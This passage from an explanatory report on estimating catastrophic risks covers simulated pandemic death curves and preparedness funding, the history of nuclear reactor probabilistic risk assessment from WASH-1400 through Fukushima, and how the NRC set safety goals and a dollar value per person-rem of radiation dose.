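Madhav and colleagues took a third approach and simulated the epidemics. Their model draws the properties of a new virus at random, spreads it through a world with realistic travel and health care, and repeats this for 100,000 versions of next year. Respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year in the simulations. The exceedance curve includes these points:

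| Deaths worldwide | Yearly probability of at least that many | Probability over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.3% | 80% |
| 10 million | 4.2% | 66% |
| 25 million | 2.6% | 48% |
| 100 million | 0.6% | 14% |

Just 1.4 percent of the simulated events cause 68 percent of the deaths.

Glennerster and colleagues' curve implies only about 240,000 deaths a year, so the three estimates differ by a factor of ten. Madhav and colleagues estimate that a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 should happen every 33 to 50 years, while Glennerster and colleagues estimate every 105. The gap is wider for 1918. AIR's model gave a return period of 100 to 200 years, while Marani and colleagues' original paper gave 400 under recent conditions, and the corrected formula gives about 800.

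Some of the difference arises because Fan and colleagues counted only influenza. That can't explain all of it, because influenza alone accounts for 1.6 million of Madhav and colleagues' 2.5 million deaths, compared with Fan and colleagues' 720,000. In 2018, Fan and colleagues also mentioned an earlier model by Madhav and others that gave a substantially smaller figure than theirs. Outsiders can't easily find out what changed, because much of the code and data is proprietary. The same is true of the AIR model.

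The two estimates differ less in dollars than in deaths. Glennerster and colleagues estimate losses of $712 billion a year, more than Fan and colleagues' $570 billion, despite estimating a third as many deaths. They value each death at $1.3 million, about twice Fan and colleagues' average, and add the earnings that children lose when schools close. Under other assumptions, their estimate ranges from $350 billion to $2.1 trillion.

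### What governments have been asked to spend

Even the lowest of these figures far exceeds what governments have been asked to spend on preparedness. After the 2014–16 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, a commission hosted by the US National Academy of Medicine proposed spending about $4.5 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Fan and colleagues' expected loss. Estimates for individual projects were lower still. Higgins reported in *Scientists have estimated the cost of stopping 11 diseases that could kill* that developing at least one vaccine for each of 11 epidemic diseases would cost a minimum of $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion.

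COVID-19 led to larger requests for pandemic funding. In 2021 a panel appointed by the G20 group of large economies called for an extra $15 billion a year in international financing. That September the White House published a $65.3 billion plan for the United States, covering seven to ten years, with the largest share for vaccines.

Governments provided much less. Congress never funded most of the American plan. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022 to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks, started with about $2 billion in total, compared with the $15 billion a year the G20 panel wanted. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Vaccines of this type had been among the first available against COVID-19.

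Relative to expected losses, spending on pandemics is much lower than spending on asteroids. NASA's recent planetary defense budget is nearly half the yearly loss from asteroids that its 2017 team estimated. The G20 panel's proposal, even if fully funded, would have been under 3 percent of the expected loss from influenza alone.

The comparison is a little unfair because a government should spend according to how much of the loss it can prevent. A complete asteroid survey, followed by deflection, could remove most of the asteroid risk, but nobody has an equivalent for pandemics. Glennerster and colleagues priced one of the more promising measures, which is to build enough vaccine production capacity and supplies in advance to vaccinate 70 percent of the world within six months of a new virus appearing. The program would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterward. They estimate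 that, after costs, it would be worth over $500 billion more than waiting until the next pandemic to build the capacity. That is an excellent return, but the gain equals only about 3 percent of the $17.8 trillion, in present value, that they expect future pandemics to cost.

Even so, the same calculation suggests that governments have underspent. The United States would gain $61 billion from a program covering only its own population, so it would not need to wait for an international agreement.

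### Panic and neglect

Public health specialists describe the usual pattern of pandemic funding as "panic and neglect", in which money arrives during an outbreak and dwindles afterward. The Ebola epidemic put pandemics on the agenda of the G7 and G20, but Fan and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found the follow-up inadequate. Shortly before COVID-19, an international monitoring board warned that the costs of controlling a serious epidemic could overwhelm existing emergency funding arrangements, according to The Week's *A world at risk*.

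Madhav and colleagues blame this partly on how people handle small probabilities. Officials tend to round a 2 percent yearly chance down to zero, although it means about a 40 percent chance over 25 years. People also rarely notice when preparation works, and a false alarm can discredit it. After the 2009 influenza pandemic turned out to be mild, some analysts concluded that the world had overinvested, which may have contributed to the complacency before COVID-19.

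Weak incentives also limit early investment in vaccine capacity. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that having the capacity for 1.5 billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year three months sooner would have been worth $1.3 trillion. Manufacturers would have collected only a small part of that, so they had little reason to build factories early. Countries face a milder version of this problem, because one country's spare capacity helps other countries get vaccines sooner.

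Madhav and colleagues propose setting a standard in advance, as engineers do. Bridge designers often plan for a wind load with a 2 percent yearly probability, and builders of critical levees plan for a flood with a 0.1 percent yearly probability. A country could commit to being able to contain any epidemic up to the level with a 5 percent yearly probability. In their simulations, a respiratory pandemic at that level kills 5.6 million people worldwide, while one at the 1 percent level kills 68 million, so the choice of standard would greatly affect the cost. A fixed standard would at least give officials a target to defend in years without a major epidemic.

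### What the historical record cannot settle

Some changes since 1918 have reduced the danger from pandemics, and others have increased it. Doctors now have antibiotics for the bacterial infections that often follow influenza, antiviral drugs, and much better hospitals. But air travel spreads a virus around the world before anyone notices it, and people come into contact with more animal viruses. Marani and colleagues found that the number of new epidemics per year has varied ninefold since 1600. If it tripled from its recent level, as they think possible within decades, the yearly probability of an extreme epidemic would roughly triple too. Glennerster and colleagues assume that the rate of the past 20 years will continue, though they acknowledge that it is historically low.

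Losses from engineered pathogens are harder to estimate because every estimate above assumes that new diseases will resemble old ones in how deadly they are and how well they spread. Someone who designed a virus to kill would be trying to break that pattern, and no past cases show how often anyone would try or succeed. Madhav and colleagues leave out deliberate releases and laboratory accidents. They say that modeling them would require information about terrorist groups' abilities and strategies and particular laboratories' safety practices. This is one reason they describe 2.5 million deaths as a lower bound.

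Nobody knows very well how much protection preparedness spending buys. Severe pandemics are so rare, and medical technology changes so much between them, that researchers can seldom compare a prepared country with an unprepared one under similar conditions. The main international assessment of preparedness checks whether a country has particular capacities, such as laboratories, but does not estimate how much they reduce the risk. COVID-19 offered the best comparison so far. In *Global health 2050*, Jamison, Summers and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the success of the best performers, such as Japan, to acting early, isolating the infected, quarantining their contacts and supporting people while they stayed home. These measures depend at least as much on competent government and public cooperation as on stockpiles, and it is not obvious how much a larger budget could increase competence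 or cooperation.

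## Reactor accident probabilities from component failures

In the early 1970s nobody could estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown by counting meltdowns, because no large reactor of the type American utilities were building had ever had one. But engineers did have records of pumps, valves and switches failing. They broke the accident down into a chain of such failures and combined the probabilities, a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The first full PRA of power reactors was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number. (The NRC is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, or AEC, in January 1975.)

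### Worst cases without probabilities

The AEC's first major accident study came out in 1957, before any American commercial reactor was running. Congress was deciding how to compensate the victims of an accident and wanted an upper limit on the damage. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that the study estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage if a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. Experts polled by the AEC put the chance of this at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The agency admitted that nobody knew the real probability or ever would.

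An update in 1965 estimated a higher toll, perhaps 45,000 deaths, mainly because reactors had grown larger. The AEC hired a company to supply the missing accident probability. With so little operating experience, the company could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, based partly on data and partly on judgment, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

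The AEC didn't need an accident probability as long as it believed that the containment building would hold in any accident. In 1966 reviewers realized that a melted core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through the containment. From then on, the AEC had to argue that a disaster was possible but very unlikely.

In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed a way to regulate on that basis. He wanted to plot the frequency of accidents across the whole range against their consequences. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, he measured consequences by the amount of radioactive iodine-131 released. A line across the graph set the highest allowable frequency, which was lower for larger releases. Farmer believed people minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the line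 to make the limit stricter for the largest releases. The line looks like an exceedance curve, but it showed the frequencies a regulator should allow. Someone still had to calculate where a real reactor's accidents would fall on the graph.

### From a broken pipe to a death toll

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to do this. AEC managers hoped that low probabilities would make the public forget the worst-case figures. Commissioner James Ramey resisted calculating deaths at all. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said, according to Wellock. Rasmussen's team of about 60 people spent three years and $4 million on the study, which examined two reactors in detail, one of each main American type.

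An accident analysis starts with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe that drains the cooling water. An event tree then traces what could happen next, branching on whether each safety system works, such as whether the emergency pumps start or the containment holds. The frequency of each path is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of every branch on the path. Rasmussen's team examined thousands of paths and concentrated on those in which the fuel melted, because only melted fuel could release a large amount of radioactivity.

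Most of the safety systems had failed too rarely to give a probability for each branch, so the team used fault trees, which Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for the American missile program. A fault tree works backward from the failure of a system to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. The analyst adds the probabilities of two faults if either is enough to cause the failure (a close approximation when both probabilities are small), and multiplies them if both faults are necessary. The team took failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves from nuclear plants when it could, and otherwise from other industries. It added estimates of operator and maintenance errors, and used expert opinion to fill the gaps.

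In an example with invented numbers, a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and either of two backup pumps can keep the core cool. Each pump fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 demands, so this path leads to a meltdown once in 10 million reactor-years. Analysts can calculate this rate without anyone having seen such an accident.

Last, the team estimated the harm. For each type of meltdown, they estimated how much radioactivity would escape, then combined the releases with weather records and census data for reactor sites. This produced 140,000 combinations, each with a probability and a number of casualties. Sorting them by number of casualties gives an exceedance curve, much like the one NASA's team later calculated for asteroids.

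### Failures with a shared cause

The multiplication in the pump example is correct only if the failures are independent. Two pumps may share a power supply or a manufacturing defect, or the same mechanic may have reassembled both wrongly. Engineers call failures from a shared cause common-cause failures. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, the pair fails about once in 1,000 demands instead of once in 10,000. A third pump would hardly help if the shared cause disabled it too, although with independent failures it would cut the probability to one in a million.

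Around 1969 General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than 1 in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, put it at about 1 in 1,000. He had allowed for causes that could make every backup fail at once, such as the defect that had disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

Rasmussen's team tried to include common causes of failure but sometimes did it badly. The NRC later appointed a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) singles out the calculation for three neighboring control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. One rod fails about once in 10,000 demands. If rods fail independently, all three fail together once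 in a trillion demands. If 1 percent of single failures involve all the rods, all three fail together once in a million demands. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind." They preferred to start from the German relay defect, the only such case in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a defect would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so a reactor would be unable to shut down in roughly 6 of every 100,000 emergencies. That is four to five times the estimate in WASH-1400.

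### The results of 1975

Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years, or once in 200 years for the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980. The most likely meltdown would kill nobody and do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. Worse accidents were much rarer:

| Deaths soon after the accident | Yearly probability, one reactor | Yearly probability, 100 reactors |
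|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The worst case that the team calculated was 3,300 early deaths, at about one in a billion per reactor-year.

The meltdown figure surprised the people who had commissioned it. Regulators had thought of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event, and the estimate was 50 times higher. Small leaks, operator errors and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk than the rupture of a very large pipe, which regulators had worried about most. These findings about causes were probably more useful than the total, because engineers could act on them. The largest single contributor at one of the two reactors was a problem with check valves, and by 1978 the plants with the same problem had dealt with it.

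The public mostly saw the executive summary, which compared reactors with other dangers. According to the NRC summary, 100 reactors were no more likely to kill 1,000 people than a meteorite striking an American city. The comparison covered only deaths soon after the accident. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the team's figures imply fewer than 10 early deaths but about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Reviewers of the draft had asked the team to label the charts "early fatalities," but the team put the explanation in a footnote instead.

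### The Lewis committee and Three Mile Island

Rasmussen's team believed its probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five either way. Lewis and colleagues were certain that this range was too narrow, but could not say how wide it should be or whether the central estimate was too high or too low. The team's weak treatment of failures with a common cause probably made the estimate too low. But the team had also often chosen pessimistic values out of regulatory habit and given operators little credit for improvising, which would have raised it. The team had also applied its results for two reactors to 98 others without widening the range. Some of those lacked a device that cut tenfold the calculated risk of a meltdown after a failed shutdown.

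Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* is more favorable to the central estimate. The company argued that the estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low. But the company also thought the error range was too small by a factor of 13. Lewis said in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen himself agreed about the uncertainty.

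In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. It also told Congress that it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Staff could still use PRA to compare designs and rank accident sequences where they had enough data.

Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had ranked this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, among the most important. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and inspection priorities did not reflect that ranking. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), investigators of the accident recognized the value of the Rasmussen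 study's methods, and the NRC's own inquiry called for more use of them.

The accident supported the ranking more than the probability. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a meltdown in the roughly 500 reactor-years the industry had accumulated by then would have been only about 2.5 percent. The NRC nevertheless based much of its later policy, including its safety goals, on such calculations. In 1988 it asked every plant to look for its weak points, preferably with a PRA.

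### Expert judgment and near-accidents

In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, a new study of five plants, including the two that Rasmussen's team had analyzed. The NRC Office of the Inspector General summarizes the study's estimates of core melt as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per plant per year. Engineers now call these figures core damage frequencies.

The analysts had better data by then, but still no direct evidence on some important questions, such as how a containment building would fail if the core melted. They put these questions to panels of specialists. The panelists studied and discussed the available evidence, then each gave a range of possible values with probabilities. The analysts averaged these answers with equal weights and ran the model many times with values drawn from the resulting distributions, so the final results reflected the experts' uncertainty.

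This addressed two of the Lewis committee's complaints, that Rasmussen's team had not labeled its guesses clearly and had lost track of some uncertainties. The NRC also commissioned a peer review of the 1989 draft because it expected to base policy on the results. In its reply, the NRC notes that a committee led by Herbert Kouts, who had served with Lewis, praised the decision to consult people outside the project.

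The experts' accuracy is harder to judge. Lewis and colleagues had defended expert opinion by pointing to horse racing, where the final odds match the results remarkably well over the long run. But bettors learn from thousands of races, and nobody has seen enough containment failures to learn that way. Lewis and colleagues also advised extra caution where there was no experience at all.

Near-accidents provide more evidence because they are much more common. Lewis and colleagues had recommended analyzing them as they occurred, and the NRC has done so since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor program. Analysts take a real event, set the probability of each failure that happened to 1, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. In the pump example, suppose one pump fails when needed. The chance that the other also fails is 1 in 100 if failures are independent,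 but about 1 in 9 if a tenth of failures have a shared cause.

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the calculated chance of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least 1 in 1,000. A significant precursor was found in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid and left only a thin lining. Analysts can also check their models without waiting for a meltdown, by adding up the calculated chances for all precursors and dividing by the reactor-years of operation. Ten events with a 1 in 1,000 chance each, over 1,000 reactor-years, would suggest a core damage frequency of about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

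But the score depends on which parts of the event the analysts treat as luck. In 1975 a worker with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that disabled many of its safety systems. Rasmussen's team calculated a 1 in 300 chance that the fire would have melted the core. Four valves had failed after five and a half hours because heavy use had drained their compressed air, but the team's calculation treated the failure as random and put the chance that it would have happened sooner at 63 percent. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a tank of gas has about a one-in-seven chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

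### Predicted and actual accidents

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives a typical core damage frequency of 3.8 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or one accident in 26,316 years for a single plant. At that rate, a world with 400 such reactors would have one about every 66 years.

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents have severely damaged the core of a large reactor: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted. That is one accident in about 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged reactor in 4,000. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of a record this bad is as follows:

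| Assumed core damage frequency | Expected accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% | 59% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Critics of PRA conclude that the calculated frequencies are too low. Some also count smaller fuel-melting accidents at early reactors, such as the one at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, which raises the observed accident rate.

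Defenders reply that the comparison mixes very different reactors. Chernobyl had an unusual Soviet design and no Western-style containment building, and no American study claimed to cover it. The last column of the table leaves it out. Utilities also improved their plants after Three Mile Island, so the early record may overstate the current risk. Three accidents are also a small sample, compatible on their own with any true rate from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000 per reactor-year. The American record is even less informative, with one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If Rasmussen's rate were correct, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time would be about 22 percent.

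Fukushima is the hardest case for defenders of these estimates. The plant's operator had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 meters, but the one that hit was about 14 meters. It flooded backup generators and electrical equipment at several reactors at once, a common-cause failure across the whole site. It is statistically reasonable to count the three meltdowns as one accident because they were not independent. But someone who hears that a reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down each year would expect all three to count when that figure is checked against the record.

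Another defense is that many published frequencies include only accidents that begin inside the plant, so a tsunami does not contradict them. That is true, but those figures are therefore not the total probability of a meltdown. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the NRC in 1984 put the uncertainty for external events such as earthquakes and floods at a factor of 10 to 30 in either direction, and said there was too little data to check the results directly.

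The record fits a rate of 1 in 10,000 well. It fits Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000 less well but doesn't rule it out. A rate of 1 in 100,000 is very hard to believe as an average for all the world's reactors and all causes, although it could be right for a particular well-protected plant. An error of about a factor of three would be a good result for a calculation made with almost no meltdowns to count. The Lewis committee was right that nobody in 1975 could have known how accurate the calculation was.

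### What the calculation leaves out

A PRA includes only the accidents that someone has thought of. According to an NRC history of the method, PRA results were realistic only if there was enough data and the engineers were imaginative enough to identify the important accident sequences.

Rasmussen's team had a good but incomplete reply to this. A large release requires melted fuel, and engineers understand what makes fuel melt, so they can work backward from a single physical condition. People adapting PRA to AI do not obviously have this advantage. The team admitted it could not prove it had found every sequence, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that would change the total much.

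Lewis and colleagues agreed that a strictly complete list of accident sequences was impossible, but disagreed about how much this mattered. In the three years since the study, nobody had found a new sequence that doubled or tripled the total risk. Some members concluded that the missing accidents might multiply the total risk by a small factor, but not by ten. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the committee, doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that a system this complex was much safer than its operating record proved.

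Design mistakes are particularly hard to include. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in a moderate wind because it twisted in a way its designers had not considered, and failure rates for cables and girders would not have predicted the collapse. Reactors have hidden defects too. At Surry in Virginia, one of the two plants Rasmussen's team had studied, inspectors later found that some emergency pumps had less water pressure at the inlet than the manufacturer required.

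The team left out sabotage, an omission Lewis and colleagues called "deliberate, and proper," because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence. Pumps fail at fairly steady rates, and two seldom fail together by chance. A saboteur would choose the combination of failures that does the most damage, and could change plans after a plant added a safeguard. Multiplying ordinary failure rates therefore can't show how often sabotage would happen. Madhav and colleagues left deliberate releases out of their pandemic modeling for a similar reason.

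Rasmussen's team argued that thick walls and backup cooling would make sabotage harder, and expected its worst consequences to be no greater than those of the worst accidents. Lewis and colleagues accepted much of this but still considered sabotage an important issue. They were more worried about conventional war, and thought that countries where it was a real possibility should design and locate their reactors differently. A core damage frequency calculated from equipment failures does not cover events like Russia's capture of Ukraine's six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in March 2022.

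## Nuclear safety goals and the price of radiation dose

A risk assessment estimates how often a reactor will melt down, but a regulator still has to decide how often is acceptable. American regulators avoided that question for decades. Federal law requires "adequate protection" of the public without defining it, and officials presumed that any plant that followed the regulations was safe enough. After Three Mile Island, two official inquiries urged the NRC to explain what level of safety it was aiming for. The NRC spent the next seven years drafting safety goals, according to its own history of them.

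### The 1986 goals

The NRC's August 1986 policy statement sets two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health. Their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

To make this checkable, the NRC set two numerical objectives, each equal to 0.1 percent of a risk that people already face:

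| | Death soon after a reactor accident | Death from cancer caused by the plant |
|---|---|---|
| People considered | Those within 1 mile | Those within 10 miles |
| Ordinary yearly risk in the US | About 5 in 10,000 (all accidents) | About 2 in 1,000 (all cancers) |
| Objective (0.1 percent of that) | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |

In a town of 10,000 people, ordinary cancers kill about 20 a year. A plant exactly at the objective would add 0.1 percent to that, or one death every 50 years. The NRC chose 0.1 percent because it thought people living near a plant would have no special concern about a risk that small. It did not derive the figure from the cost of making reactors safer.

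The objectives limit the risk to an average individual, regardless of how many people live nearby. A plant that just meets the cancer objective would cause an expected one death every 500 years if 1,000 people live within 10 miles, and two a year if a million do. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, pointed this out in 1985. The goal for society as a whole therefore has no separate numerical limit.

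An earlier version of the objective averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of the plant. Narrowing the area to 10 miles made the objective stricter, because people close to the plant would receive larger doses. It also left out cancers farther away, where many more people would each receive a small dose.

### Limits on core damage and large releases

To check a plant against these objectives, analysts must calculate how radiation would spread from the site and how many people would escape in time. For routine decisions, the NRC uses two simpler limits. Core damage frequency should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The frequency of a large early release, an uncontrolled release before the people nearby have evacuated, should be below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. A plant that just meets the first limit also meets the second if no more than one in ten core damage accidents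 leads to such a release.

A plant at the limit of one large early release in 100,000 years meets the objective for early deaths as long as the release would kill no more than 1 in 20 of the people within a mile. A plant at the limit of one meltdown in 10,000 years meets the cancer objective as long as an average meltdown would eventually kill no more than 1 in 50 of the people within 10 miles.

The NRC first proposed a stricter limit. In its 1986 statement, it proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large." The staff worked on a definition for years and settled on a release big enough to kill at least one person outside the plant. In 1993 they reported that a one-in-a-million limit would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives however "large" was defined, and the Commission let them stop. The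 Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for utilities, introduced the term "large early release" in 1995, and two years later the NRC staff proposed the limit of 1 in 100,000.

The core damage limit is not very demanding. If 100 reactors were all exactly at the limit, about one would melt down every century. The worldwide record of one damaged reactor in about 4,000 reactor-years is worse than the limit, although that record includes Chernobyl. Designers of newer reactors have aimed for 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. In 1990 the Commission applauded that target but refused to make it a requirement.

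The NRC uses the goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, not as binding limits on individual plants. When it reviewed a sample of risk assessments in 1990, the plants' calculated risks were below the health objectives, but the Commission considered the calculations too uncertain to use as licensing standards.

### The proposal to give large accidents extra weight

The advisory committee had proposed a more ambitious system in 1980. Each limit had an upper value that no plant should exceed and a lower value to aim for. For society as a whole, the committee compared reactors with coal. It estimated that air pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which is a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. It proposed that reactor accidents should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount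 of electricity, and preferably fewer than two. The limits on early deaths were five times stricter.

The committee also wanted to count a death in a large accident as worse than a death in a small one. It raised the number of early deaths to the power 1.2 to get "equivalent" deaths:

| Early deaths in one accident | Equivalent deaths | Weight per death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
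| 100 | 251 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3,981 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 63,096 | 6.3 |

Plants would have had to spend up to $5 million to prevent each equivalent early death. Preventing an accident that would kill 1,000 people would have justified spending about $20 billion, instead of $5 billion if each death counted once.

Farmer had bent his limit line in 1967 for a similar reason, and some regulators have gone much further. Dutch guidelines for chemical plants require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times rarer. A disaster that kills 1,000 people in one place can destroy a community and overwhelm its hospitals, which 1,000 separate accidents that each kill one person would not do. But if an agency with a limited budget pays four times as much to prevent a death in a large accident, it will save fewer lives overall. The NRC left the extra weight out of its own drafts. The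 weight might have changed few decisions anyway, because a factor of four is small compared with the uncertainty in the frequency of large accidents.

### Criteria dropped from the final statement

The NRC's first draft, in 1982, also proposed that core melts should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and that utilities should reduce risk beyond the health objectives wherever this cost less than $1,000 per person-rem avoided. A person-rem is a unit of total dose. If 1,000 people each receive a hundredth of a rem, their total dose is 10 person-rem. The revised version, which the Commission adopted in 1983 for a two-year trial, applied the cost test mainly to plants that failed one of the other objectives.

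The 1986 statement dropped both criteria. The advisory committee had supported a limit on core melts but worried that cost-benefit analysis would become the main factor in safety decisions. In place of the core-melt number, the Commission wrote that it would seek reasonable assurance that no American plant would ever have such an accident. Nobody could check whether a plant met that goal. In 1990 the Commission told its staff that 1 in 10,000 was a very useful benchmark, and the staff never stopped using a dollar value for radiation dose. The staff now rely on the two dropped criteria for much of their practical decision-making, although the statement has not changed since 1986.

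### From $1,000 to $5,200 per person-rem

Regulators first put a dollar value on radiation dose to deal with routine releases from reactors, not accidents. In 1974 they held a hearing on how much utilities should spend to reduce these releases, and needed a price for the dose avoided. Published estimates ranged from $10 to $980 per person-rem, according to the NRC's review of the policy. The Commission found no consensus and in 1975 adopted an interim value of $1,000, which lasted for 20 years.

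Meanwhile, estimates of the harm from radiation rose. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, argued for $100 per person-rem, which it equated with $1 million per life saved. At that ratio, $1,000 per person-rem equaled $10 million per life saved. By 1995 the NRC was using a cancer risk about seven times higher, so the same $1,000 implied about $1.4 million per life saved.

In 1995 the NRC replaced the interim figure with a calculation. It multiplied a VSL of $3 million by the health risk from one person-rem, 7.3 in 10,000:

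$3 million × 0.00073 = $2,190

It rounded this to $2,000. The current figure is based on a VSL of $9 million, the average of the values that the Department of Transportation and the EPA were using, and on the EPA's estimate of the risk of fatal cancer:

$9 million × 0.00058 = $5,220

An NRC notice (2022) gives a rounded value of $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars, and recommends repeating the analysis with $2,600 and $7,800 to see whether the result changes. The staff had published a draft of the revision more than six years earlier, in 2015. Using the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation now assigns to a statistical life would raise the price to about $8,200.

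### Pricing a retrofit

The NRC uses this price when it considers requiring a change at an already licensed plant. Suppose a new valve would reduce the annual chance of a release of a million person-rem by 1 in 100,000, averting an average of 10 person-rem a year. Such a release would cause about 580 fatal cancers, so the valve would prevent 0.0058 expected deaths a year, or about one death every 170 years.

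If the plant has 30 years left to run, the benefit is as follows:

| Value per person-rem | Benefit per year | Present value at 3 percent | Present value at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,000 | $196,000 | $124,000 |
| $2,000 | $20,000 | $392,000 | $248,000 |
| $5,200 | $52,000 | $1.02 million | $645,000 |
| $7,800 | $78,000 | $1.53 million | $968,000 |

A valve that costs $500,000 fails the test at $2,000 per person-rem and passes at $5,200. Those results count only the radiation dose, but NRC analysts also include property damage outside the plant. If the release would also cause $100 billion of damage to land and property, preventing it would be worth another $1 million a year, about 19 times the health benefit.

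A proposed change usually has to pass a screening test first. Unless the NRC considers the change necessary for adequate protection, its rules allow a retrofit only if it would substantially increase safety and the increase justifies the cost. The staff use the safety goals to judge what is substantial. A cut in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly qualifies. A plant whose core damage frequency is already below that level cannot achieve a cut that large, so decisions on proposals for these plants depend more on managers' judgment and on how likely the containment is to fail.

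### The decision on filtered vents

The Fukushima reactors had small containment buildings, and operators had to release steam during the accident to keep the buildings from bursting. A filter on the vent can trap most of the radioactive particles in that steam. Several European countries had installed such filters after Chernobyl. In November 2012 the NRC staff recommended filters for the 31 American reactors with similar containments, at a cost of roughly $15 million each.

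The staff's cost-benefit calculation did not support the recommendation, but they argued that factors they could not express in dollars, such as the value of a backup if everything else failed, justified filters anyway. In March 2013 the Commission ordered utilities to install vents that would work during a meltdown, but sent the filter proposal back for further study. In August 2015 it ended the work without requiring filters. By then the staff had estimated that the cancer risk to people near these plants was already far below the safety goal.

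A rough calculation shows why filters failed the cost-benefit test. A $15 million filter costs about $1.2 million a year when spread over 30 years at a discount rate of 7 percent. If a meltdown happens once in 50,000 reactor-years, the filter has to prevent about $60 billion of harm per meltdown to justify that cost. That is equivalent to 30 million person-rem at $2,000 per person-rem, or about 12 million at $5,200. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimated in 2013 that the whole Fukushima accident, with three melted reactors, would expose the Japanese public to just under 5 million person-rem. Health effects on that scale could not justify a filter at either price.

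Damage to land and property might justify requiring filters. Japanese officials have estimated the cost of compensation and cleanup outside the Fukushima plant at more than $100 billion. Filters would not prevent all such damage, since radioactive material can escape by other routes, and the industry argued that pumping water onto the melted fuel would trap much of the material more cheaply. Still, an analyst could conclude that filters are or are not worth their cost, depending on which reasonable assumptions they made about property damage and the chance of a meltdown.

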